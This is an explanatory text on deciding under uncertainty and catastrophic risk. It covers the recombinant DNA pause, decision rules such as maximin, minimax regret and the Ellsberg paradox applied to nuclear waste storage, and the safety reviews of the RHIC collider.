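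There is little evidence on how large option values are in practice. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, part of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forest is worth to people in other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa, respondents wanted compensation for giving up a year in which to learn more that was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey was small and neither case involved a possible catastrophe, but the results suggest that option value varies too much for a regulator to assume that it will determine the decision.

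### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a modified strain might escape from a laboratory and spread a dangerous gene. The biochemist Paul Berg had already put off an experiment with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters.

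In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists worldwide to hold off on two types of experiment. The first would have given antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that lacked it. The second would have joined DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a cell. The letter asked only for careful thought before experiments with other animal DNA, and the rest of the field carried on. The pause was voluntary, and researchers appear to have kept to it.

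This was active postponement, because the letter also called for an international meeting to work out what to do next. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter appeared. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. The most dangerous experiments, such as those with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, would still have to wait. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health replaced these provisional rules with detailed guidelines for the research it funded.

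The pause mainly produced a better list of options. Before 1974, the obvious choice had been between doing an experiment in an ordinary laboratory and not doing it. At Asilomar, the participants supported "biological containment", which meant using bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They combined this with physical barriers of several strengths, so researchers could choose precautions to suit each experiment. The pause produced little new evidence about how dangerous the experiments were, and researchers ran the main tests of the danger only later in the decade.

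The result was semi-closure, in which research went ahead but the participants expected to revise the precautions as they learned more. The National Institutes of Health began to relax its guidelines within a few years. The weakened bacteria were important because, although the rules could be changed later, an organism's escape might have been irreversible, and the bacteria made it more likely that an accident would end by itself.

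The organisers also kept the agenda narrow, concentrating on laboratory safety and leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. This made agreement possible in a few days, but outsiders had not accepted those limits. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own pause on the riskier experiments at local universities. It let them resume in 1977, after a panel of residents studied the matter and recommended extra safeguards.

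The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research had to decide on what they knew in 1974, so some people are wrong to conclude from the absence of a catastrophe since then that the pause was unnecessary. A stronger reason to be careful with the precedent is that their situation was unusually favourable, because the delay was short, few laboratories could yet do the work, and no patient was waiting for a medicine that depended on it.

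### When waiting is a mistake

Delaying a technology loses some of its benefits, even if it eventually arrives. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. If a government delays drilling for oil by five years, people never get those five years of earlier use. In the worked example, suppose that the technology would bring in 10 in each of five periods before its final effect, and that learning whether it was safe took all five. Deploying now would be worth 50 and waiting would be worth 40, so the regulator should not wait. But if the possible loss were 2,000 rather than 200, deploying now would have an expected value of −310. When a catastrophe is possible, then, the lost benefits justify deploying now only if they are very large or the catastrophe is very unlikely.

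A more serious objection to waiting is that the problem may worsen in the meantime, and that harm may also be permanent. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two irreversibilities with opposite implications. A policy against pollution imposes unrecoverable costs, such as the price of filters on power stations, which is a reason to wait for more information. But the pollution may do permanent damage, so there is also a reason to adopt the policy at once. Pindyck concludes that the balance depends on how large the uncertainties are and how fast people will resolve them.

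Whether postponement is cautious therefore depends on what people postpone. Postponing the release of a new organism keeps both options open, but postponing cuts in greenhouse gases lets the gases build up, and some of them stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Sunstein calls postponing "wait and learn" and acting early "act, then learn", and thinks the second may be better for climate change. Postponing a new technology can either keep options open or allow permanent damage. In the original example, if the technology would stop a spreading crop disease that did permanent damage worth 35 while the regulator waited, waiting would be worth only 5, against 10 for deploying now.

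Waiting also has no value when it cannot reduce the ignorance, as the OECD notes. Suppose that research would reveal the answer 40 per cent of the time, but there is an even chance that the government will cancel it. Then r, the chance of learning the answer, is 0.2 and waiting is worth 8, so the regulator should deploy. Part of this uncertainty is agentive, since she can commit money and set a date for the review but cannot bind every future minister. The reviewers may also keep asking for more evidence. Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn, in *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support*, point out that decision-makers cannot wait until scientists know the probabilities and expected values for every policy option. A decision to postpone should therefore state at the start which findings would be enough to end the delay.

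Rivals raise a different problem, familiar from arguments about pausing AI development. One country's restraint achieves little if another deploys the same technology and the harm crosses the border. Suppose a rival will deploy during the waiting period with probability q. If it does, the regulator's country suffers the full loss of 200 if the technology is bad, but can still adopt it later and gain 50 if it is good. Waiting is then worth 0 if the rival deploys and 40 if it doesn't, which gives an expected value of 40×(1 − q). This is more than 10 as long as q is below 0.75. If the rival would also capture all the gains from a good technology, q has to be below 0.375.

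So a rival alone is not enough to defeat the case for waiting. The regulator needs to know how likely the rival is to go ahead and what her country would lose by coming second. Her own choice may also affect q. Two countries that each expect the other to deploy may both deploy, although both would prefer to wait together. Berg and his colleagues reduced this danger by addressing their letter to scientists everywhere and calling for a joint meeting, so that nobody had to hold back alone or indefinitely.

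## Rules for choosing when outcomes are known but probabilities are not

A government choosing among a fixed set of options may know every possible outcome of each option but have no idea how likely each outcome is. Hansson illustrates this with a choice among three methods for storing nuclear waste. Only three states of the world matter: the rock stays stable, a geological catastrophe occurs, or people dig into the store. For simplicity, he assumes that the last two cannot both happen. The utility assigned to each outcome could reflect how much radiation people would receive.

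| | Stable rock | Geological catastrophe | Human intrusion | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | −1 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Method 2 | 0 | −700 | −900 | −900 |
| Method 3 | −20 | −50 | −110 | −110 |

Method 2 does no harm in stable rock but is by far the worst method in either disaster. Method 1 is almost as good in stable rock and much less harmful otherwise. Method 3 does some harm even if nothing goes wrong, but it is the best method in a geological catastrophe.

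### Choosing without any probabilities

A cautious government could look only at the worst that each method can do, which the last column of the table shows. The least bad of these figures is −100, so a government that follows maximin chooses method 1. The mathematician John von Neumann first proposed maximin as a strategy against an intelligent opponent, and the statistician Abraham Wald extended it to choices in which the only "opponent" is nature. This was a large step. An opponent who wants to hurt you will look for the weak point in whatever you choose, so you have good reason to expect the worst. Rock has no such aim. (Terrorists looking for radioactive material do, so maximin makes more sense for human intrusion than for earthquakes.)

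Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. Suppose engineers improve method 1 so that it scores −60 rather than −100 in a geological catastrophe, and nothing else changes. Its worst outcome is still −100, so maximin gives the government no reason to prefer the improved version. The leximin rule fixes this by comparing the second-worst outcomes when the worst are equally bad, then the third-worst, and so on until there is a difference. Here the second-worst outcome is −60 for the improved version and −100 for the original, so the government chooses the improved version.

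Maximax, the opposite of maximin, is the rule of choosing the option with the highest best-case score. Here that is method 2, which scores 0 in stable rock. The government would gain one point over method 1 if the rock is stable, but lose another 600 or 800 points in a disaster. It is hard to see how a public authority could defend this choice.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the two. The chooser picks a number α between 0 and 1 to express how pessimistic she is, and gives each option an index:

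index = α × worst utility + (1 − α) × best utility

With α at 1 this is maximin, and with α at 0 it is maximax. In the waste example, the indices are −1 − 99α for method 1, −900α for method 2 and −20 − 90α for method 3. Method 2 has the highest index only if α is below 1/801, so even an extreme optimist would normally choose method 1. Nobody would choose method 3, whatever her α, because both its best and its worst outcomes are worse than those of method 1. Its good score in a geological catastrophe is neither its best nor its worst, so it doesn't count. (Authors disagree about which outcome the index should weight. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, puts the weight on the best case, so 0.9 marks an optimist in his version and a pessimist in Hansson's.)

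Savage proposed minimax regret, which compares each result with the best result the government could have had. The regret for a cell is the best utility in its column minus the utility in the cell. In a geological catastrophe, for example, the best result is −50, from method 3. Method 1 scores −100, so its regret is 50.

| | Stable rock | Geological catastrophe | Human intrusion | Largest regret |
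|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Method 2 | 0 | 650 | 800 | 800 |
| Method 3 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Method 3 has the smallest maximum regret, 20, so the government chooses it. Minimax regret and maximin are both cautious rules, but they select different methods. A disaster that would be equally bad under every option matters a great deal under maximin but not at all under minimax regret, because no choice could have made it less bad.

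A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice among the others, even if the new option is not chosen. Suppose an engineer proposes a method 4, which scores −30 in stable rock, −800 in a geological catastrophe and −40 after human intrusion. Its largest regret is 750, so the government won't choose it. But the best result after human intrusion is now −40 rather than −100, which raises the regrets in that column to 60 for method 1 and 70 for method 3. These are now the largest regrets for the two methods, so the government switches from method 3 to method 1. Anyone whose list of options is unfinished may therefore have to revise her choice each time somebody adds a bad option.

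Finally, the government could treat the three states as equally likely. The principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Jacques Bernoulli, allows this when there is no reason to think one state more likely than another. The expected utilities are then

- method 1: (−1 − 100 − 100)/3 = −67
- method 2: (0 − 700 − 900)/3 = −533
- method 3: (−20 − 50 − 110)/3 = −60

so the government chooses method 3. But suppose that a geologist divides "stable rock" into dry, damp and wet rock, none of which makes any difference to the harm. There are now five states, and if each has a probability of 1/5, the results are

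- method 1: (−1 − 1 − 1 − 100 − 100)/5 = −40.6
- method 2: (0 + 0 + 0 − 700 − 900)/5 = −320
- method 3: (−20 − 20 − 20 − 50 − 110)/5 = −44

and method 1 is best. Nobody has learned anything about the rock, yet the choice has changed. The principle works for a die because its six faces are physically alike, which gives us a reason to count them as six equal cases. Stable rock and human intrusion are not alike in any such way. According to Betz, most Bayesian statisticians seem to concede that no starting probabilities are free of subjective judgement.

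### How the choice depends on the probability of disaster

Suppose now that geologists can say how likely a disaster is. Let q be the probability that one of the two disasters happens, and suppose that each is equally likely. The average utility in a disaster is then −100 for method 1, −800 for method 2 and −80 for method 3, so the expected utilities are

- method 1: −1×(1 − q) − 100q = −1 − 99q
- method 2: 0×(1 − q) − 800q = −800q
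- method 3: −20×(1 − q) − 80q = −20 − 60q

Methods 1 and 2 are equally good when 701q = 1, which makes q about 0.14 per cent. Methods 1 and 3 are equally good when 39q = 19, which makes q about 49 per cent.

| Probability of disaster | Method with the highest expected utility |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.14% | Method 2 |
| From about 0.14% to about 49% | Method 1 |
| Above about 49% | Method 3 |

This also explains why assigning equal probabilities gives inconsistent results. If two of three equally likely states are disasters, q is 67 per cent. If two of five are, q is 40 per cent. A government that assigns equal probabilities because it claims to know nothing about the rock is assuming that disaster is quite likely, and how likely depends on how the table divides the possibilities into states.

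The economist John Harsanyi thought that a rule that ignores probabilities could not be rational. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines that you live in New York and have two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are a poor job in New York and death on the way to Chicago, so you must stay in New York, however safe the plane and however much you want the other job. You could also never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi sees the fault as a failure of continuity, since your behaviour depends entirely on an unlikely misfortune and doesn't change as its probability shrinks towards zero.

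He was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to derive principles of justice, though only under special conditions. Later writers used those conditions to defend precaution. Defenders of maximin can reply that the example is unfair because airlines have long records of crashes, which makes the traveller's choice close to a decision under risk. They propose maximin for people who have no such records.

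This reply is right about the plane, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose engineers improve method 3 so that it scores 0 in stable rock, 0 in a geological catastrophe and −101 after human intrusion. Compared with method 1, it is then better by 1 point in stable rock, better by 100 in a geological catastrophe and worse by 1 after human intrusion. Maximin still selects method 1, because its worst score is −100 rather than −101. The government can see that this is a poor choice without numerical probabilities, because method 1 would have the higher expected utility only if human intrusion were more likely than not and a geological catastrophe extremely unlikely.

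Harsanyi concedes that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but says this happens only when it does about as well by expected utility as the expected-utility rule. The original waste table fits this claim. With q below 49 per cent, method 1 falls short of the best expected utility by at most 1 point, and even if disaster is certain it falls short by only 20. The government can see without knowing q that method 1 is never far from the best, so it can choose method 1 with some confidence. This depends on the particular numbers in the table, though, and a government that followed maximin without checking them would sometimes do badly.

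### When the probability has a range

Geologists who study a site will usually know something about q, but not its exact value. Suppose they put it between 0.05 and 1 per cent, with 0.1 per cent as their best estimate. Method 1 overtakes method 2 at 0.14 per cent, which is inside that range, so expected utility alone does not settle the choice.

A Bayesian would tell the government to use a single probability. The objection is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has never tossed a particular coin may put the probability of heads at 1/2, and so will someone who has tossed it a million times and seen heads half the time. As Hansson recounts, the philosopher Charles Peirce concluded in 1878 that we need two numbers to express a state of belief, one for the probability and another for the amount of knowledge behind it.

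Daniel Ellsberg argued that this second number should affect what people do. In his example, now called the Ellsberg paradox, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you choose between bets that pay $100 or nothing.

| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning | Lowest expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
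| I | Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| II | Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

Most people prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. No set of probabilities fits both preferences. If you prefer I to II because it seems more likely to win, you must think red is more likely than black. But yellow wins in both III and IV, so preferring IV for the same reason means you must think black is more likely than red. Maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz index cannot explain the pattern either, because every bet can pay $100 or nothing and their largest regrets are equal.

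Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately. Among the other decision theorists who tried the bets, Howard Raiffa felt guilty about his choices and analysed them further, while Savage kept to his even though his own theory forbids them. Savage's persistence is awkward for his theory but does not refute it, since intelligent people can persist in a mistake.

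*Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 1995) reports a series of studies in which people disliked vague bets when they judged a clear bet and a vague one together, but the dislike seemed to disappear when they judged only one. This weakens the case for special rules, because it makes the dislike harder to treat as a stable judgement about the value of a vague bet. It does not settle the question, because a government choosing a site does compare its options side by side, and people may notice more when they compare.

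### Rules for a range

**Maximin expected utility.** The government calculates the expected utility of each method for every admissible probability, finds the lowest figure for each method, and chooses the method whose lowest figure is highest. In the urn, this gives the usual preferences, as the last column of the table shows. (It cannot account for the minority who prefer II to I and III to IV.) For the waste, the figures are:

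| | q = 0.05% | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | −1.05 | −1.10 | −1.99 |
| Method 2 | −0.40 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| Method 3 | −20.03 | −20.06 | −20.60 |

Every method does worst at 1 per cent, so the government compares −1.99, −8.00 and −20.60 and chooses method 1. The rule largely avoids Harsanyi's objection. If you know that the probability of a plane crash is at most one in a million, and death is a hundred thousand times as bad as the Chicago job is good, the lowest expected utility of flying is still positive, so the rule favours flying.

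In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed what preferences a person must have to follow this rule. One requirement is uncertainty aversion: if she considers two options equally good, she must consider choosing between them at random at least as good as taking either one. Suppose that one of two geological faults will move, and that the probability that it is the northern one is between 20 and 80 per cent. A store built on either fault scores −100 if that fault moves and 0 if the other does, so the lowest expected utility of each site is −80. If the government tossed a fair coin to choose the site, the expected utility would be −50 whichever fault moved. A person following the rule would therefore prefer the coin toss to either site.

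Their other special condition, certainty-independence, is that mixing both options with the same sure outcome never changes which one she prefers. The standard theory requires this for mixing with any third option, but the two faults show why that is too strong for her. Mixing the southern site half and half with the northern one gives her −50 for sure, whereas if she mixes it with itself, her worst case is still −80.

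Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who meets these two conditions, along with some ordinary ones such as consistent ranking, chooses as if applying maximin expected utility to some set of probabilities. The proof does not show that everyone ought to meet the conditions or that the set matches the evidence. A very timid person could meet all the conditions while acting as if q might be 90 per cent.

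**Ellsberg's index.** Maximin expected utility makes no use of the geologists' best estimate. Ellsberg proposed to combine it with the worst case:

index = ρ × expected utility at the best estimate + (1 − ρ) × lowest expected utility

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is the chooser's confidence in the estimate. The indices are −1.99 + 0.89ρ for method 1 and −8 + 7.2ρ for method 2, so the government should choose method 2 only if ρ is above about 0.95. The threshold is high because method 2 is only 0.3 points better at the best estimate but 6 points worse at the top of the range. If the range ended at 0.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, a confidence of about 0.79 would be enough. The choice therefore depends heavily on the top of the range, which is probably the figure that the geologists can defend least well.

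**Gärdenfors and Sahlin's threshold.** Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin dealt with this by grading each probability for reliability. The chooser sets a minimum reliability, discards every probability that falls below it as not a serious possibility, and applies maximin expected utility to the rest. Suppose the geologists have good evidence for figures up to 0.12 per cent and only weak evidence for higher ones. With a strict threshold, the range ends at 0.12 per cent, the lowest expected utilities are −1.12 for method 1 and −0.96 for method 2, and the government chooses method 2. With a lenient threshold, figures up to 1 per cent remain and the government chooses method 1. The threshold usefully makes the difficult judgement explicit, but ignoring a probability because its reliability falls just short is a strange way to treat weak evidence of a disaster.

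A less abrupt alternative is to weight each probability by its reliability and use the average. Hansson cites an analysis of nuclear reactor safety that did this. If the government gave a weight of 0.9 to a q of 0.1 per cent and 0.1 to a q of 1 per cent, the average would be 0.19 per cent and it would choose method 1. So a Bayesian can make the cautious choice too, without any special dislike of vagueness. Hansson thinks most people would find this rule too optimistic. It ranks bets I and II on the urn equally if black and yellow have equal weight, whereas most people clearly prefer bet I.

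**Levi's three tests.** The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed to pass the options through three tests in a fixed order:

1. Keep an option only if it has the highest expected utility for at least one admissible probability and one admissible way of valuing the outcomes.
2. Of the options that remain, keep those that best preserve the chance to take the others later.
3. Of these, choose the one with the best worst case, which is roughly maximin expected utility.

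Method 3 fails the first test, since it is not the best method for any q in the range. Methods 1 and 2 both pass. If engineers could retrieve the waste under method 1 but not under method 2, only method 1 would pass the second test, for much the same reason that people choose semi-closure. If the two were equally hard to reverse, the government would apply the third test and choose method 1 anyway.

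Critics call maximin pessimistic because its user acts as if nature were against her. Levi replied that this does not apply to him, since he uses it only to choose among options that have passed his earlier tests. Suppose a third site, far from both faults, scores −60 whichever one moves. Under maximin expected utility, the government prefers it to either fault, since −60 is better than −80. Levi would reject it at the first test because, for any probability, one of the two faults has an expected utility of −50 or better, so the third site is never the best.

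If the government is willing to toss a coin between the faults, the disagreement disappears, because −50 for certain is better than −60 under either rule. But officials might reasonably refuse to choose a site for nuclear waste by tossing a coin. They would then have to weigh a sure −60 against an expected utility that could be as low as −80. It seems a weak reason to risk −80 that the third site is never the best.

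### Free information and broken plans

The case for waiting to learn depends on free information being harmless. This is true for people who maximise expected utility, but critics argue that it fails for people who use maximin expected utility, and that such people also abandon their own plans.

The urn provides an example of both. Suppose you have taken bet IV, which pays on black or yellow and has known expected winnings of $67. A friend who has seen the ball offers to tell you whether it is yellow, after which you may switch to bet III, which pays on red or yellow. If the ball is yellow, both bets win, so switching makes no difference. If it is not yellow, you are choosing between black and red. The probability of black is now between 0 and 2/3, and that of red is between 1/3 and 1. The lowest expected winnings are $0 for black and $33 for red, so you switch to bet III.

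But you knew in advance that if you let your friend speak, you would in effect end up with bet III, which you value at $33, instead of bet IV, which you value at $67. You would therefore ask your friend to keep quiet, and might pay up to $33 for the silence. If your friend speaks anyway, you will break the plan you thought best at the start.

One reply is that the information does you no harm if you resolve to keep bet IV whatever you hear. But when your friend says "not yellow", your own rule will give you a reason to switch. A government has the same problem if it announces that it will build a store whatever the next survey shows, because ministers may not feel bound by the announcement when the survey arrives.

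You could instead make your earlier and later judgements agree by enlarging the set of probabilities, combining every possible probability of yellow with every possible division of the rest between red and black. But the larger set includes probabilities of red from 1/9 to 1, although you know that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. You would also prefer bet III to bet IV from the start, when the rule was meant to explain the opposite preference. These problems seem to outweigh the benefit of consistency.

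A third reply is to expect less of the rule. In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, Seamus Bradley (not the Bradley who wrote with Drechsler) argues that when uncertainty is severe, rationality may only rule out some options and leave the choice among the rest open. For example, if we stop after Levi's first test, both red and black are still permissible when you hear "not yellow", because each would be the better bet for some mixture of balls. You may then keep bet IV as you planned, but you may also switch, so the rule still allows inconsistency, though it no longer forces it on you.

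Bradley also defends sets of probabilities against the related objection that they allow dilation, in which new evidence makes a belief vaguer whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose you have tossed a fair coin and not looked at it. An expert who has seen the coin, and knows whether the rock is stable, tells you only whether "the coin landed heads" and "the rock is stable" are both true or both false, or whether just one of them is true. If you had no idea whether the rock was stable, either answer leaves you with no idea whether the coin landed heads, although you had put the probability at exactly 1/2. This is less absurd than it sounds, because you have learned that the coin is linked to something you know nothing about. But it could still lead you to turn down a bet on heads that you would have accepted before.

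How much this matters depends on the decision. In the urn, the worst mixture depends on the bet. It has no yellow balls for bet III and no black balls for a bet on black. In the waste example, every method does worst at the highest q, so a government that uses maximin expected utility acts just like an expected-utility maximiser who puts q at 1 per cent. Such a government never has a reason to refuse a free survey whose reliability it knows. The objection is more serious for choices like the one between the two faults, where bad news for one option would be good news for another.

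### What the chooser needs to know for each rule

Some rules require only a ranking of the outcomes, while others also require knowing how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose that method 3 scores −90 rather than −50 in a geological catastrophe. The ranking of the outcomes in the table doesn't change, so maximin, leximin and maximax each lead to the same choice as before. But method 1's largest regret falls from 50 to 10, while method 3's stays at 20, so minimax regret now leads to method 1. If the three states are equally likely, the expected utility of method 3 falls from −60 to about −73, so method 1, at −67, is also better by that rule. A government that can rank levels of radiation but can't say how much worse one is than another therefore has no basis for using minimax regret or expected utility.

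| Rule | Information about probabilities | Information about values | Further judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, leximin, maximax | None | A ranking of outcomes | None |
| Hurwicz index | None | Utilities | Degree of pessimism, α |
| Minimax regret | None | Utilities | Which options belong on the list |
| Equal probabilities | None | Utilities | How to divide up the states |
| Expected utility | One probability for each state | Utilities | None |
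| Maximin expected utility | A set of admissible probabilities | Utilities | Where the set ends |
| Ellsberg's index | A set and a best estimate | Utilities | Confidence in the estimate, ρ |
| Gärdenfors and Sahlin's threshold | A set, with a reliability for each probability | Utilities | The lowest acceptable reliability |
| Levi's tests | A set of admissible probabilities | One or more sets of utilities | Which options keep others open |

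Two people with the same evidence can still disagree about the judgements in the last column. Hansson recommends that analysts try several rules and compare the results, since the choice between rules is open to debate. The comparison is more informative if they also vary the judgements in that column. In the waste example, lowering the top of the range from 1 per cent to 0.12 per cent changes the choice under maximin expected utility, but keeping the original range and replacing that rule with Levi's tests does not.

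## Expected value when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous

In the nuclear waste example, the probability of a disaster was around 1 in 1,000, and the utilities differed by a few hundred points. For some technologies, the worst outcome is the death of everyone on Earth, and experts put its probability at less than one in a million or even one in a billion.

A tiny probability should not be treated as zero when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose an experiment would produce medical knowledge that saves 10 lives, but has a 1 in 10 million probability of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 800 lives, against 10 saved, so the experiment should not be run, even though it would almost certainly do no harm.

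A regulator who ignores every probability below one in a million would approve an experiment that would save 10 lives but had about a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone. If she considered such experiments one at a time, she would also approve a thousand of them. Together they would save 10,000 lives but have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, which is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. If applicants submitted the same experiments as a single programme, the probability would be above her limit and she would have to consider it. Her limit is arbitrary because the danger is the same however the experiments are grouped.

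*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) notes that governments spend large sums studying asteroid impacts, although experts put the probability of a large one at about one in a billion per year.

The probabilities in such cases are rough, but that is no reason to leave them out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers, who also had no large statistical trials to draw on, had warned against the launch. When "doing nothing" is one of the options, someone has to choose using whatever estimates there are.

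### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose that a group of experts calculates that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only its probability if the experts' argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A mean that the argument is sound. The probability we want is then

P(X) = P(X|A)×P(A) + P(X|not A)×P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound. The experts have told us only P(X|A). Suppose we think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the probability of the catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Then

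P(X) = 0.000000001×0.999 + 0.001×0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the experts' figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the experts refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. Beyond a certain point, then, a smaller number gives no more reassurance, and it is more useful to check the argument.

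The correction matters only when the experts' figure is very low. The same doubts would hardly change a figure of 10 per cent. A probability of one in a billion can also rise much further than it can fall, which answers the objection that a flaw could just as well mean the danger is smaller than the experts think.

Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a study of a biomedical database, which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study found errors in about 11 per cent of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. These figures are only a rough guide, since many errors do not affect a paper's conclusion and physicists may make fewer of them.

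A safety argument can go wrong in three places:

- The theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which produces more heat.
- The theory may be right but the model too simple. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium.
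- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The hardest figure to estimate is P(X|not A). If the proof that a bridge will stand contains a mistake, the bridge may still stand, and we are left with whatever probability of collapse we would have given without the proof. In the example, if P(X|not A) were one in a billion rather than one in 1,000, the total would stay at about one in a billion. The formula therefore matters most when someone has described a way the disaster could happen and we rely on the argument to rule it out.

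Critics worried that the reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping it has no plausible way of doing so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two expected losses cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper and find that, even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that we should take the experts' figure at face value, the probability of the catastrophe is still about one in 10 million.

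A second argument for safety can reduce the risk. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But two arguments that rely on the same theory may fail together.

### The collider reviews

Physicists have had to make safety arguments of this kind for particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at almost the speed of light. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which collides gold nuclei. Members of the public asked whether it might create a black hole. According to Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm these fears but seems to have started another, by mentioning a hypothetical particle called a strangelet.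 Wilczek then joined three other physicists in a review for the laboratory. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three possible disasters:

- A collision might create a black hole that swallows the Earth.
- Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a collision might start a change to a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
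- A collision might create a strangelet, a lump of matter that contains many "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might absorb nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole Earth.

They thought that known physics ruled out all three. Gravity in the collisions would be far too weak to make a black hole, and a dangerous strangelet would require several unlikely conditions at once, including a cold lump of matter forming in an extremely hot collision, which physicists have compared to making an ice cube in a furnace. But the theories behind such arguments can change. Wilczek had given theoretical reasons why present-day accelerators could not make black holes, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions.

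The reviewers therefore also used an argument that depends less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with one another and with planets and stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions were dangerous, we should see the results. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at energies like RHIC's have occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC was expected to produce about 2×10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's total by the cosmic-ray total gives an upper limit of 2×10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would change the state of empty space. For gold, which is much rarer in cosmic rays, the limit is 2×10⁻²⁶.

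To assess the risk from strangelets, the reviewers looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Cosmic rays have hit iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times with enough energy to match an earlier accelerator, without destroying the Moon. This evidence may not apply to RHIC, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would move through the Moon so fast that it might break up, whereas one made in a head-on collision at RHIC could be almost at rest and survive.

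Dar, De Rújula and Heinz tried to close this gap by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Such collisions could make slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode, so the observed number of exploding stars limits how often this happens. But if strangelets decay, they could disappear before they reach a star and still last long enough on Earth to do harm. Jaffe and colleagues thought the assumptions needed to escape these limits were far-fetched. They added, correctly, that escaping a limit does not make the disaster more likely. But it does mean that we have to rely on theory again.

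The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark identify a different gap in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* Even if most planets were destroyed, all living observers would find that theirs had survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety. The gap matters most for a change in the state of empty space, because such a change would arrive without warning and leave no one to record it. It matters less for strangelets, because we could survive and notice if they destroyed the Moon or a distant star.

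RHIC had been running for five years by the time the gap in the original argument was discovered. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair the argument by using the date of the Earth's formation. If disasters were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, yet the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the probability of accelerators destroying the Earth is less than 10⁻¹² per year. But *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* finds a fundamental error in this reasoning. A danger that threatens only planets that already exist is no worse for late planets than for early ones, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence about how likely such a danger is.

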